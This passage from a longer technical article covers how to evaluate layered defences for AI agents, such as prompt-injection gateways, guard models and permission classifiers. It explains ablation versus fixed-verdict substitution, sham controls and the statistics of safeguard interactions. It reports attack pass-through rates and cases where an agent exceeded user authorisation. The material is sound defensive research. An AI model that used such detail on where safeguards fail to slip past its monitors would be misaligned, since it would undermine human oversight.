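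Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a safeguard like this in its "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether the agent may take a risky action without asking the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first has flagged, so it can release a flagged action but can't block one the first stage let through.

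If a tester switches the second stage off, the flagged actions still have to go somewhere.

| Second stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.4% | 17% |
| Off, flagged actions blocked | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Off, flagged actions allowed | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows are Anthropic's measurements, from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The last row follows from the design, since a classifier stops nothing if its flags have no effect. The second stage's removal loss is −10.4 points if flagged actions are blocked and 83 points if they are allowed. Neither figure measures how well the second stage tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. With only 52 cases, 17% is about nine actions and 6.6% is about three. A tester could also send flagged actions to the user,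 but Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figures describe the launch version of the mode, which has since become the default on four of Anthropic's plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### One gateway and four operations

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, İpek Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Edip Gümüş measured this ambiguity on BARBICAN, a gateway built by their own research group. It sits between a language model and external tools and tries to block text with planted instructions. Its documentation describes four tiers. The first looks for known attack patterns, and the second scores how close a prompt's meaning is to known attacks. The third sets two thresholds on that score. The fourth, the arbitrator, is a small neural classifier that judges prompts whose scores fall between the thresholds. The gateway is fail-closed,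 meaning it blocks any prompt that the tiers leave unresolved.

The benchmark had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. With everything switched on, the gateway stopped 80.67% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4.16% of harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, of which 96.8% were attacks.

The researchers compared four operations that other studies all report as ablation:

- deletion switches the arbitrator off;
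- substitution runs it as usual but overwrites its verdict with a fixed answer;
- repair corrects a fault in it;
- transplant puts a different classifier in its place.

If the arbitrator is deleted, the gateway needs another way to handle the 7,453 prompts. It can allow them, leave them unresolved, or use its built-in fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, which treats each prompt as if the arbitrator had judged it "malicious".

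| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, prompts allowed | 674 | 5.4 points |
| Deleted, prompts left unresolved | 135 | at most 1.1 points |
| Deleted, built-in fallback | 12 | −0.1 points |
| Verdict always "malicious" | 12 | −0.1 points |
| Verdict always "benign" | 140 | 1.1 points |

The removal loss differs by a factor of 56 across the three deletions, and even its sign depends on which deletion the tester chooses. When the fallback replaces the arbitrator, the gateway becomes slightly safer, because the fallback blocks the 12 prompts that the arbitrator had released, all of which were attacks.

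Allowing the prompts takes them out of review, so the fail-closed rule no longer applies to them. A later check on allowed prompts blocked 6,767 of them again, and the other 686 got through. An ordinary ablation table would report the first row and attribute 673 stopped attacks to the arbitrator, but the fail-closed rule had been responsible for much of that blocking. In the intact gateway, the arbitrator called 1,342 prompts benign, and the gateway blocked 1,330 of those anyway.

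### The bound on a stage's verdicts

Let B be the set of inputs that reach a stage. A "malicious" verdict always leads to a block. A "benign" verdict releases an input only if a separate release rule also admits it, and otherwise the input stays unresolved and the system blocks it. Let A be the part of B that a benign verdict can release. Then

- for an input outside A, both verdicts end in a block;
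- for an input in A, "malicious" blocks it and "benign" releases it.

Two versions of the stage can therefore lead to different decisions only on A, however much their verdicts differ elsewhere. A tester can find A by making the stage always answer "malicious", then always answer "benign", and listing the decisions that differ. The first substitution blocks all of A and the second releases all of it. In BARBICAN, A contained 152 prompts, including the 12 that the arbitrator had released. The arbitrator's verdicts could affect about 2% of the prompts it received.

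The same argument limits what a better classifier could add. Split A into harmless inputs, A_h, and attacks, A_a. The fixed answer "malicious" is right on A_a and wrong on A_h, so a perfect classifier makes |A_h| more correct decisions. Compared with the fixed answer "benign", it makes |A_a| more. Its gain over the better of the two fixed answers is therefore at most

min(|A_h|, |A_a|).

All 152 prompts in BARBICAN's A were attacks, so |A_h| = 0. Even a perfect classifier in that position could not have beaten a component that labelled every prompt "malicious". The arbitrator received 237 harmless prompts, but the release rule admitted none of them.

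The bound rests on three assumptions. The release rule must use only the verdict, not, for example, the classifier's confidence. The stage must not affect inputs that never reach it, and one input must not change how the system treats the next. BARBICAN breaks the last assumption by keeping a reputation record for each user, though the record changed at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator.

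The bound also covers only the effects a stage has through its verdicts. SafeHarness, an independently built defence for agents, runs a language-model check only when a text pattern matches, and flags the input if either the pattern or the model detects an attack. Since the pattern has already matched, the model can't change the flag, and A is empty by design. The published ablation removes the pattern and the model together, so it can't separate their effects. But the model does rewrite the text that the agent receives, which may protect the agent in a way that counting flags would miss.

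### Better classifiers in the same place

A wrong setting made BARBICAN's arbitrator split words into the wrong units, and it ranked attacks below harmless prompts more often than not. Its AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, was 0.39, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The repair raised it to 0.86.

The gateway nevertheless got slightly worse, stopping 41 fewer attacks. The repaired arbitrator labeled 2,747 prompts "benign", about twice as many as before. Although it was the better classifier, 93.3% of those labels were wrong because nearly every prompt it received was an attack. The gateway released 53 of the prompts labeled benign, up from 12, and all 53 were attacks.

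Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then tested Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier, as the arbitrator. It had an AUC of 0.92 on the prompts that reach the arbitrator and correctly recognised 202 harmless ones, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed in total. In the second tier, which decides what the arbitrator sees, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions. The share of attacks stopped rose from 80.67% to 81.31%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. Testing the classifier only as the arbitrator would have missed these improvements.

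The two upgrades also interact. Alone, the new arbitrator gave 8 more correct decisions than the original gateway and the new second tier gave 139 more, but together they gave 532 fewer, so the interaction is −532 − 8 − 139 = −679 correct decisions. The new second tier's scores satisfied a release condition that had never been met in the intact gateway, and 735 of the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts now led to a release. Better components can therefore enlarge A, and a bound measured on one configuration doesn't carry over to the next.

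A similar shift occurred during BARBICAN's development, when a correction to another component took away the arbitrator's influence. An early version compared prompts with a memory of stored attack patterns that included entries from the test set. In that version, 18,830 prompts reached the arbitrator, 60.5% of them attacks, and a benign verdict could release 3,309 harmless ones. After the developers cleaned the memory, a benign verdict could release no harmless prompts.

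### When deletion and substitution agree

To test whether BARBICAN is a special case, the researchers simulated a cascade from the stored scores of public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 first blocks high-scoring prompts, allows low-scoring ones and passes the rest to Llama Guard 3. Of the same 25,000 prompts, 3,541 reached Llama Guard 3, and 47.75% of those were attacks. A benign verdict from Llama Guard 3 could release 1,231 harmless prompts and 778 attacks.

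Here the second classifier was clearly useful. It made 972 more correct decisions than a fixed answer of "malicious", out of a possible 1,231, and 519 more than a fixed answer of "benign", out of a possible 778. Deleting the classifier changed 2,253 decisions if the system allowed the prompts and 1,288 if it left them unresolved. Replacing it with the two fixed answers changed 1,288 and 721 decisions. Either test would lead a reader to roughly the same conclusion.

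The researchers then varied which prompts reached the second classifier, taking 3,000 at a time from different parts of Prompt Guard 2's ranking, and how many of those prompts a benign verdict could release. When the release rule admitted a tenth of the prompts, deletion with the prompts allowed had more than nine times the effect of substitution. The ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7 when the rule admitted half of the prompts, and between 0.24 and 0.68 when it admitted all of them. Deletion can therefore also understate the influence of a stage's verdicts.

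The benefit of a classifier also depended on the mix of prompts. When attacks and harmless prompts were about equally common, Llama Guard 3 with a suitable threshold achieved 70% of the possible gain over always giving the better single answer, while a weak classifier achieved almost none. When at least 97% of prompts were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions out of 3,000.

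The figures from BARBICAN should not be taken as typical. The researchers chose what to test on their own system, though they report every run and have released the records. An in-house generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. On an independent set of real prompts, the gateway stopped only 31.2% of attacks and blocked 18.0% of harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 78.2% and blocked 16.9%. The simulation mostly uses the same 25,000 prompts, and when the researchers left out the generated ones, no evenly mixed groups remained.

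The independent set helps separate the effect of the strict release rule from that of a high proportion of attacks. Only 43.65% of the real prompts that reached the arbitrator in that set were attacks, so a good classifier could have helped. The transplanted Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 114 of these prompts as benign, but the gateway still blocked all 114. The release rule was enough to cancel the arbitrator's influence even when attacks did not dominate. The bound does not depend on these data and applies to any stage that meets its assumptions.

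### Older versions of the problem

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally had already faced this problem. They ablate a component, such as a single neuron, by overwriting its value during a run, and its measured importance depends on the replacement value. Common replacements are zero, the component's average value, and its value on another input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that overwriting a component does damage. Overwriting deletes the information the component computed about the input, and only this damage reflects the component's importance. It can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting a value that belongs to a different input or that conflicts with the other components in a way that never occurred in training.

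Their method, optimal ablation, writes in the constant that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average loss, a measure of how far the output departs from the original, when the constant a replaces the component. If another method draws a replacement A at random, without regard to the input, its average loss is an average of the values g(a), and so

E[g(A)] ≥ min g(a).

Writing in zero and writing in the average both remove all information about the input, so any loss above the minimum must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from writing in zero and 33.0% of the loss from writing in the average, so most of the importance measured by the older methods was an artefact.

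Deleting BARBICAN's arbitrator and allowing the prompts it would have judged resembles spoofing, because the later parts of the gateway then treat those unresolved prompts as approved. The equivalent of optimal ablation is to compare the arbitrator with the better of the two fixed verdicts.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance in neural networks. Frank (2026) searched twelve language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, for the components that lead them to refuse requests. In the largest, the effect of ablating a single component was up to 58 times weaker. Ablation also missed components that he found by interchange, which substitutes a component's output instead of removing it.

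Statisticians had a similar dispute about measuring how much a prediction depends on one variable. A common method shuffles that variable's values among the cases without refitting the model. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) showed that this misleads, because the model has to predict for combinations of values unlike any it was fitted to. An alternative from Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018) drops the variable and refits the model. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* connects both lines of work to layered defences, where removing one stage changes the inputs the others receive.

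### Retuning what remains

After removing a safeguard, a tester can leave the others at their old settings or retune them, which is the equivalent of refitting. The two choices measure different losses. Suppose a stack lets through 10% of attacks and blocks 4% of legitimate requests. Without its input filter, it lets through 25% of attacks but blocks only 1% of legitimate requests. Engineers then make the remaining guard model stricter until the stack again blocks 4% of legitimate requests, and attack success falls to 16%. The removal loss is 15 points at the old settings and 6 points after retuning to equal usefulness. The 9-point difference is protection that the guard model could always have provided but that wasn't needed while the filter was there. As with the two detectors that shared a cut-off, the 15-point loss applies if the filter crashes and the 6-point loss applies if the team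 retires it.

The effect of removing one stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier can depend on whether the other is readjusted. Its engineers made the first stage strict because the second would clear most of the false alarms. Without the second stage and with nothing else changed, fewer dangerous actions get through (6.6% instead of 17%), but the classifier blocks about 20 times as many harmless ones. A team that removed the second stage would probably relax the first, and more dangerous actions could then get through. Anthropic doesn't report what share of dangerous actions the first stage would miss if it were relaxed to 0.4% false alarms, so we don't know whether the removal loss at equal usefulness is positive or negative.

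In the simulated cascade, ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, began with a threshold chosen for ordinary traffic. When at least 97% of the prompts reaching the second classifier were attacks and the release rule admitted all of them, it made several hundred fewer correct decisions out of 3,000 than the better fixed answer. With a threshold chosen for the prompts it received, it made up to 52 more correct decisions than the fixed answer. An ablation that removes an upstream filter and keeps the old settings can therefore attribute losses caused by the old threshold to the missing filter.

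If a tester retunes a threshold on the same attacks used to measure the result, the retuned stack looks better than it is, and the removed safeguard looks less important. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş chose thresholds on one half of the prompts and tested them on the other, keeping near-copies of a prompt in the same half. They still describe the retuned gains as upper bounds, because an operator may not have labelled examples of the traffic that reaches a stage.

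### Sham safeguards

A safeguard does more than judge inputs. It may add text to the agent's context, slow it down, or make it try again. Removing the safeguard takes all of this away at once. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by giving some patients a sham treatment, which copies the procedure without the part that is supposed to work. A sham safeguard sits in the same place and intervenes about as often, but has no information about what is harmful. The full effect then splits into two parts:

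real − none = (real − sham) + (sham − none).

The first part is what the safeguard's judgement contributes, and the second is the effect of having something there at all.

For a classifier, random verdicts can serve as the sham. In the simulated cascade, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced Llama Guard 3's verdicts with 200 sets of random ones that had the same share of "malicious" answers. On the main benchmark, all 200 did significantly worse than the real classifier. On the independent set of 2,003 prompts, only 9 did. Llama Guard 3 was close to guessing on the prompts it received there, with an AUC of 0.56. Deleting it and allowing those prompts still changed 311 decisions on that set, and someone running a conventional ablation could easily have attributed that effect to the 
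value of its judgement.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran a similar test on a guard that uses a second model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions before it takes them. If the model predicts a violation, the guard blocks the action, returns the prediction to the agent and prompts it to revise the action. The researchers kept the guard running but altered the predictions. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B on office-style digital tasks. Safety adherence measures how well the agent kept within its permitted tools, resources and information flows.

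| Guard | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text instead | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Irrelevant text raised safety by 11.8 points, more than the 8.3 points we would attribute to the predictions if we compared only the first two rows, as an ablation does. Compared with irrelevant text, the real predictions lowered safety by 3.5 points and raised task completion by 10.5. The predictions mainly made the agent more useful, and it didn't need accurate forecasts to become safer by this measure.

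However, the irrelevant text is an imperfect sham. The guard uses the altered prediction to decide whether to block an action, so it may have blocked more actions than the real guard did. An agent that gets less done has fewer chances to break a rule, and the guard with inverted predictions is an extreme case of this. Matching the sham's blocking rate to the real guard's would remove that explanation. Extra effort is another possible cause. Averaged over the four models tested, runs with the real guard used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as runs with no guard, partly because the agent had to revise its actions. A second attempt may be safer regardless of the feedback's content.

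For written safety rules, the natural sham is neutral text of the same length. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses this design for messages between agents. It freezes 959 runs just after a coordinating agent has written its message, then continues each one under several conditions: the next agent receives the original message, no message, a neutral message with the same number of words, or the original message only after committing to its action. Everything before the message is identical, so a difference between the neutral message and no message can't come from the original's content. A tester could do the same with a rule in an agent's instructions.

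A researcher can also check whether the act of removal itself does damage. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a particular pattern from a language model's internal activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. As a negative control, it does the same in a model whose candidate pattern had failed an earlier test. If that model's behaviour also changed, the removal procedure would be a likely cause.

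Sham controls remain rare in tests of whole safeguards. *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* includes one in a factorial experiment with 11,700 trials, which crosses four gate types with two sources of temptation and two ledger states. Its abstract reports that the real gate was the dominant factor, with a partial eta squared of 0.924 (the share of variation linked to a factor after excluding variation linked to the other factors). The abstract gives no separate result for the sham gate, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the gate's judgement and how much from the mere presence of a gate.

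The software around a model can have a similar effect. In the simulated market of *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), an apparently strong guardrail result depended largely on the scaffold, the code that organises what the models see and do. The paper recommends isolating changes to the protocol before making any claim about a guardrail.

### Switching off only the output

In a live system, engineers can leave a component running and discard only its output. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes such a test of an agent's memory, which reminds a programming agent of parts that already exist so that it doesn't build them again. For 14 days, the system would detect and record when a reminder was due but not deliver it. In a separate 14-day experiment, one component, a gate, would not run at all.

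If the agent duplicates nothing during the first test, either the reminders weren't needed or no occasion for one arose. The records of undelivered reminders help distinguish these cases. The plan, registered before testing began, counts zero duplications as evidence that the memory isn't needed only if at least five reminders would have been due. A safeguard can run in the same way, with its verdicts logged but not enforced, as long as the test system can't cause real harm.

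### What an ablation table must state

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* also examined reports of tests on 19 layered defences against planted instructions. In 16 cases, each part's contribution was measured by removing or isolating it. Only one report stated clearly what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage. None gave the number of attacks among the inputs reaching a later stage, and none tried a fixed verdict. The sample came from keyword and database searches, not a systematic review, but it suggests that readers usually can't tell what a published removal loss measures.

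An ablation table for a stack should give the following for each safeguard:

- The number of inputs that reached it, the share that were attacks, and how many harmless inputs and attacks its verdict could release.
- What happened to those inputs after removal: allowed, blocked, left unresolved or sent to a fallback.
- Which outcomes count as a block. BARBICAN can also allow a request in a limited form, which its developers count as allowed. Counting it as blocked removes nearly all of the arbitrator's effect, while the figure for every other component changes by at most 42 decisions.
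- The results with its verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign".
- Whether anyone retuned the remaining safeguards, and to what rate of blocked legitimate requests.
- The result with a sham in its place, if the safeguard adds text, delay or further attempts.

The fixed verdicts take at most two runs, and engineers can repeat them automatically whenever the system changes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built such a check and planted faults in 42 versions of the simulated cascade. When the fault was a release rule that never released anything, the check detected it in all 42. A comparison of overall accuracy detected it in 20, and a monitor of the classifier's AUC detected it in none, because the classifier was working. For faults inside the classifier, the AUC monitor did better than the fixed verdicts, so a team needs both.

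## How is synergy estimated and told apart from noise?

To find synergy, testers have to choose which combinations of safeguards to run and how many attacks to try on each. The smallest test designs can't detect an interaction, and a design that tests every combination doubles in size with each added safeguard.

### Which combinations to run

| Design | Configurations for k safeguards | For k = 5 |
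|---|---|---|
| Removals only | k + 1 | 6 |
| Additions only | k + 1 | 6 |
| Both | 2k + 2 | 12 |
| Two-by-two, for one chosen pair | 4 | 4 |
| Half of all subsets | 2^(k−1) | 16 |
| All subsets | 2^k | 32 |

Testing only removals gives each safeguard's removal loss, and testing only additions gives its standalone effect, but neither design provides a figure to compare these with. Testers who have run only removals can get that comparison by measuring one more configuration, the unprotected system. This gives the stack's total protection, which the removal losses must sum to if the stack is additive. For the earlier safeguards A and B, the losses sum to 75 points and the total is 50, so the two safeguards interact.

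Running both tests shows which safeguards interact, but not which ones they interact with. Suppose removing any one of four safeguards loses 25 points more than adding it alone gains. The interacting pairs could be A with B and C with D, A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C. All three arrangements give the same ten measurements.

A two-by-two test measures the interaction between two safeguards, A and B, by running neither, each alone and both, while everything else stays fixed. A team that has already tested the removal of each safeguard on its own needs only one more configuration, the stack with both A and B removed, to measure how the two interact when the rest of the stack is in place.

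Testing every subset of safeguards shows every interaction in every setting, but ten safeguards have 1,024 subsets. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested two families of defence for language-model applications and acknowledges that its design can't separate interactions from additive effects. It says the way to measure interactions is a full factorial, which tests every subset and would take only four configurations for two families. For larger numbers of defences, it suggests a fractional factorial, which tests a carefully chosen part of the full set.

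### What a fraction confuses

Suppose a third safeguard, C, does nothing in any combination, while A and B behave as before. A tester runs four of the eight subsets: A only, B only, C only and all three. The protection is 10, 15, 0 and 50 points. The usual estimate of C's effect is the average protection with C minus the average without it:

(0 + 50)/2 − (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 points.

C seems useful because the only run that contains both A and B also contains C. Its apparent 12.5-point effect is half of the 25-point interaction between A and B. Statisticians call this aliasing. The design gives one number for two effects, and no analysis can separate them. The estimates for A and B, 22.5 and 27.5 points, are correct here only because C has no interactions that could be mixed into them.

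The NIST handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* gives the general rule that in half of a three-factor design, each factor's effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two. Experimenters accept this if they believe in "sparsity of effects", meaning that interactions are small compared with the effects of single factors. If they stop believing it, they can run the other half, as NIST describes for a four-factor design. Here the other half is the unprotected system and the three pairs. C's estimated effect in that half is −12.5 points, and averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct value, zero.

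Aliasing is less of a problem in larger designs. With four factors, testing half of the 16 subsets is enough to separate single effects from pair interactions, but the pair interactions are aliased with each other. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this design for four components of an agent, R, S, X and M. It did not test one change at a time because R and S might help only in combination. But in its eight subsets, the interaction of R and S is aliased with that of X and M, so a large estimate would not show which pair was responsible.

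Testing only half of the combinations of five factors aliases each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three factors, meaning the two effects can't be separated. A trial protocol, *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, uses this design for five components of a health programme because its theory predicts no sizeable three-way or four-way interactions. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six factors, which aliases pairwise interactions only with four-way interactions.

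For safeguards, theory sometimes predicts a large high-order interaction. In the earlier model of three routes to the same harm, only the full stack gives any protection, 60 points. Suppose we test only half of the eight subsets. If that half contains the unprotected system and the three pairs, the attack success rate is 60% in every run, so all three safeguards look useless. In the other half, each safeguard appears to contribute 30 points. The average contribution over all eight subsets is 15. Testing only half the subsets is therefore a poor way to save runs when one harm has several routes.

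Even a half fraction needs too many runs when the list of safeguards is long. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 pieces of prompt text in 21 runs, with at most three pieces per prompt. A full factorial would need 32,768 runs. A pilot that tested the bare prompt and each piece added alone guided the choice of runs. Twenty-one runs can help find the few pieces that matter, but they are too few to estimate the interactions of all 105 pairs separately. This kind of pilot would also give low priority to any safeguard that works only in combination with another.

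### How many attempts are enough

In terms of attack success rates, the interaction of two safeguards is

I = r_A + r_B − r₀ − r_AB,

where r₀ is the rate with neither. If testers run n separate attempts on each of the four systems, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repetitions, is

SE = √{[r₀(1 − r₀) + r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B) + r_AB(1 − r_AB)] / n}.

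With 200 attempts per system and measured rates of 60%, 50%, 45% and 10%, the estimated synergy is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.8275/200), or 6.4 points. The 95% interval is 25 ± 1.96 × 6.4, or about 12 to 38 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the synergy is clear, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Each of the four terms is at most 0.25, so the standard error is never more than 1/√n. The effect of A averaged over the systems with and without B has half the standard error of the interaction, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many attempts.

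Small interactions are expensive. To detect one of size δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, testers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the four r(1 − r) terms) / δ².

If the variances stay the same, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,600 attempts per system, or more than 10,000 in total. But an interaction of that size would make the joint rate 30% instead of 10%, which increases the variance and raises the requirement to about 3,000 attempts per system.

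Many tests are far smaller, so a finding of "no significant interaction" is usually weak evidence that the safeguards don't interact. With 200 attempts per system, an estimate of zero would still have an interval of about ±14 points. To claim that two safeguards don't interact, testers should decide in advance how small an interaction they would ignore and show that the whole interval lies within that bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses fixed bounds of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Safeguard testers could do the same by running the full stack twice and analysing the second run as if a safeguard had been removed.

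The formula fails for a system with no successful attacks, because r(1 − r) is then zero and the system seems to add no uncertainty. But 200 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

### The same prompts and near-copies of prompts

Testers can reduce the noise by trying the same attack prompts on all four systems. Some prompts are harder to stop, and if each system gets its own random sample, one may get more of the hard ones. With shared prompts, the tester scores each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, calculates the interaction for each prompt, averages the results and takes the standard error from their spread.

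Suppose adding a safeguard never helps an attack, A alone and B alone stop different prompts, and every prompt gives the same result each time. The standard error in the example then falls from 6.4 to 3.1 points, and the interval narrows to between 19 and 31. If B alone instead stops every prompt that A alone stops, the standard error is 4.4 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing for comparisons of two language models. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the numbers in it imply one half, which would lower the required test from 969 questions to 727.)

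Pairing removes only the noise from the choice of prompts. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and testers reduce that noise by running each prompt several times. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each prompt twice cuts the variance of a score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and further runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against making answers consistent by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, because this changes the system under test and can even increase the variance between prompts. Attackers who adapt to each stack will write different prompts for each, so testers can pair only the attackers' goals.

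Near-copies of prompts have the opposite effect and increase the standard error. If 200 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 20 attacks, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the 200 prompts contain only as much information as 20. The true standard error is about 20 points, and the 25-point interaction has an interval from −15 to 65. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each group of related prompts as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles rewordings by resampling whole questions.

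It also cites Messing (2026), which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error were double the 6.4 points, the interval would run from about 0 to 50 and the synergy would no longer be certain.

### One lucky score can inflate every removal loss

Every removal loss subtracts the same number, the attack success rate of the full stack. If that one measurement is too low, all the removal losses are too high by the same amount.

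Suppose five additive safeguards each contribute 8 points and together lower attack success from 60% to 20%. In 200 attempts on the full stack, a tester sees 28 successes instead of the expected 40, so the measured rate is 14%. A result that low has a probability of about 2%. If tests with one safeguard removed come out near the expected 28%, each removal loss is about 14 points instead of 8. The losses sum to about 70 points, although the stack appears to prevent only 46. A chance shortfall of 12 successes therefore makes all five safeguards seem to do more inside the stack than alone.

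Developers can also cause this error by how they choose a stack. If they try ten equally good versions, keep the one with the lowest measured rate, and reuse that measurement in the ablation, each removal loss will be about 4.4 points too high on average.

Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008), in *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, argue that something similar happened in a large heart-failure trial that compared an implanted defibrillator and the drug amiodarone with one placebo group. Among patients with more severe symptoms, the defibrillator showed no benefit and the drug appeared harmful. Earlier trials had found that sicker patients gained most from defibrillators. Across seven sets of subgroups, the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92, although only the defibrillator reduced deaths in the trial as a whole. The shared placebo group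 would explain a correlation of about 0.55. In a direct comparison of the treatments, without the placebo group, the difference between the milder and more severe cases was no longer significant.

They conclude that chance variation in the placebo group is the more likely explanation, though the evidence is not decisive. The probability of a correlation this high was 5.2%, and they had no data on individual patients. They generally advise being more suspicious when comparisons that share a group agree, because a chance error in that group moves all the comparisons together, while a real effect of one treatment moves only that treatment's comparison.

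If an attacker has several routes and each safeguard closes one, the losses from removing each safeguard really are all large. They can also all appear large because the full stack's measured result was lucky. Testers can tell these explanations apart by measuring the full stack again with new attempts, because the luck is unlikely to repeat.

They can also give the full stack more attempts from the start. If every stack gets the same number of attempts and the variances are similar, any two removal losses have a correlation of 0.5. If the full stack gets m times as many attempts as each reduced stack, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + m). For k removals, the most efficient choice of m is √k, so a test with five removals should run the full stack about 2.2 times as often as each reduced stack.

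### Searching many interactions

Five safeguards can form 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 groups of four and one group of five, for 26 possible interactions in total. If none of these interactions exists and a tester checks each at the 5% level, 1.3 of them will look significant on average.

Holm's procedure corrects for running many tests. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, applies Holm's procedure across all comparisons, including those a researcher might leave out of the report. Its alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false claims among the findings and misses fewer real effects.

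Medical statisticians disagree about whether comparisons that share a control group need a correction for multiple testing. According to *The use of complex clinical trials*, sharing a control group, rather than using separate ones, lowers the chance of at least one false positive but raises the chance of two or more. The expected number stays the same. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments shouldn't have to correct for sharing a control. By the same reasoning, a company that decides separately whether to keep each of five safeguards may not need a correction, but a researcher who searches 26 interactions and reports the largest does need one.

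Retesting on new attacks is more convincing than a statistical correction for the number of interactions tested. The researcher searches for interactions on one set of attacks, picks one or two candidates, and measures only those on a separate set. This also helps avoid overestimating the interaction, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large.

### Dividing up the protection

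No measurement divides the 25-point interaction of A and B between them. The Shapley value, a safeguard's marginal contribution averaged over all k! orders in which the stack could be assembled, does so by convention:

φ_i = (1/k!) × the sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)].

A contributes 10 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 22.5. B's is (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5. The two sum to 50, and each includes half of the interaction.

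*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The values sum to the total, a player that never changes anything gets zero, two players that always contribute the same amount get equal values, and each player's values add when two games are combined. In a stack of k safeguards, each safeguard comes last in 1/k of the orders, so its removal loss has a weight of 1/k in the average. Its standalone effect has the same weight because it comes first in another 1/k of the orders, and its contributions to partial stacks make up the rest.

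Duplicate safeguards each have a removal loss of zero, but their Shapley values are equal and positive. This is the usual argument for preferring Shapley values to removal losses. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a team in which every agent has a clone. But a Shapley value is an average, and it also hides the duplication. Three invented pairs, each with 50 points of joint protection, show this.

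| Pair | Standalone effect | Removal loss | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 50 | 0 | −50 | 25 |
| Additive | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Useless unless together | 0 | 50 | +50 | 25 |

A team that deleted one safeguard would lose no protection in the first pair, half in the second and all of it in the third, even though the Shapley values are identical. Duplicating a safeguard also halves its Shapley value, so a 50-point guard model with a duplicate would rank below an unrelated 30-point filter. Shapley values also depend on what "removing" a component means, as *Agents that Matter* (2026) found for teams of agents.

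### Dividends and interaction indices

Harsanyi dividends keep the information that the average loses. The dividend of a set of safeguards is the protection that appears only when the whole set is present, after subtracting everything its smaller subsets already account for. For one safeguard it is the standalone effect, and for two it is the interaction I. For three it is

d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C).

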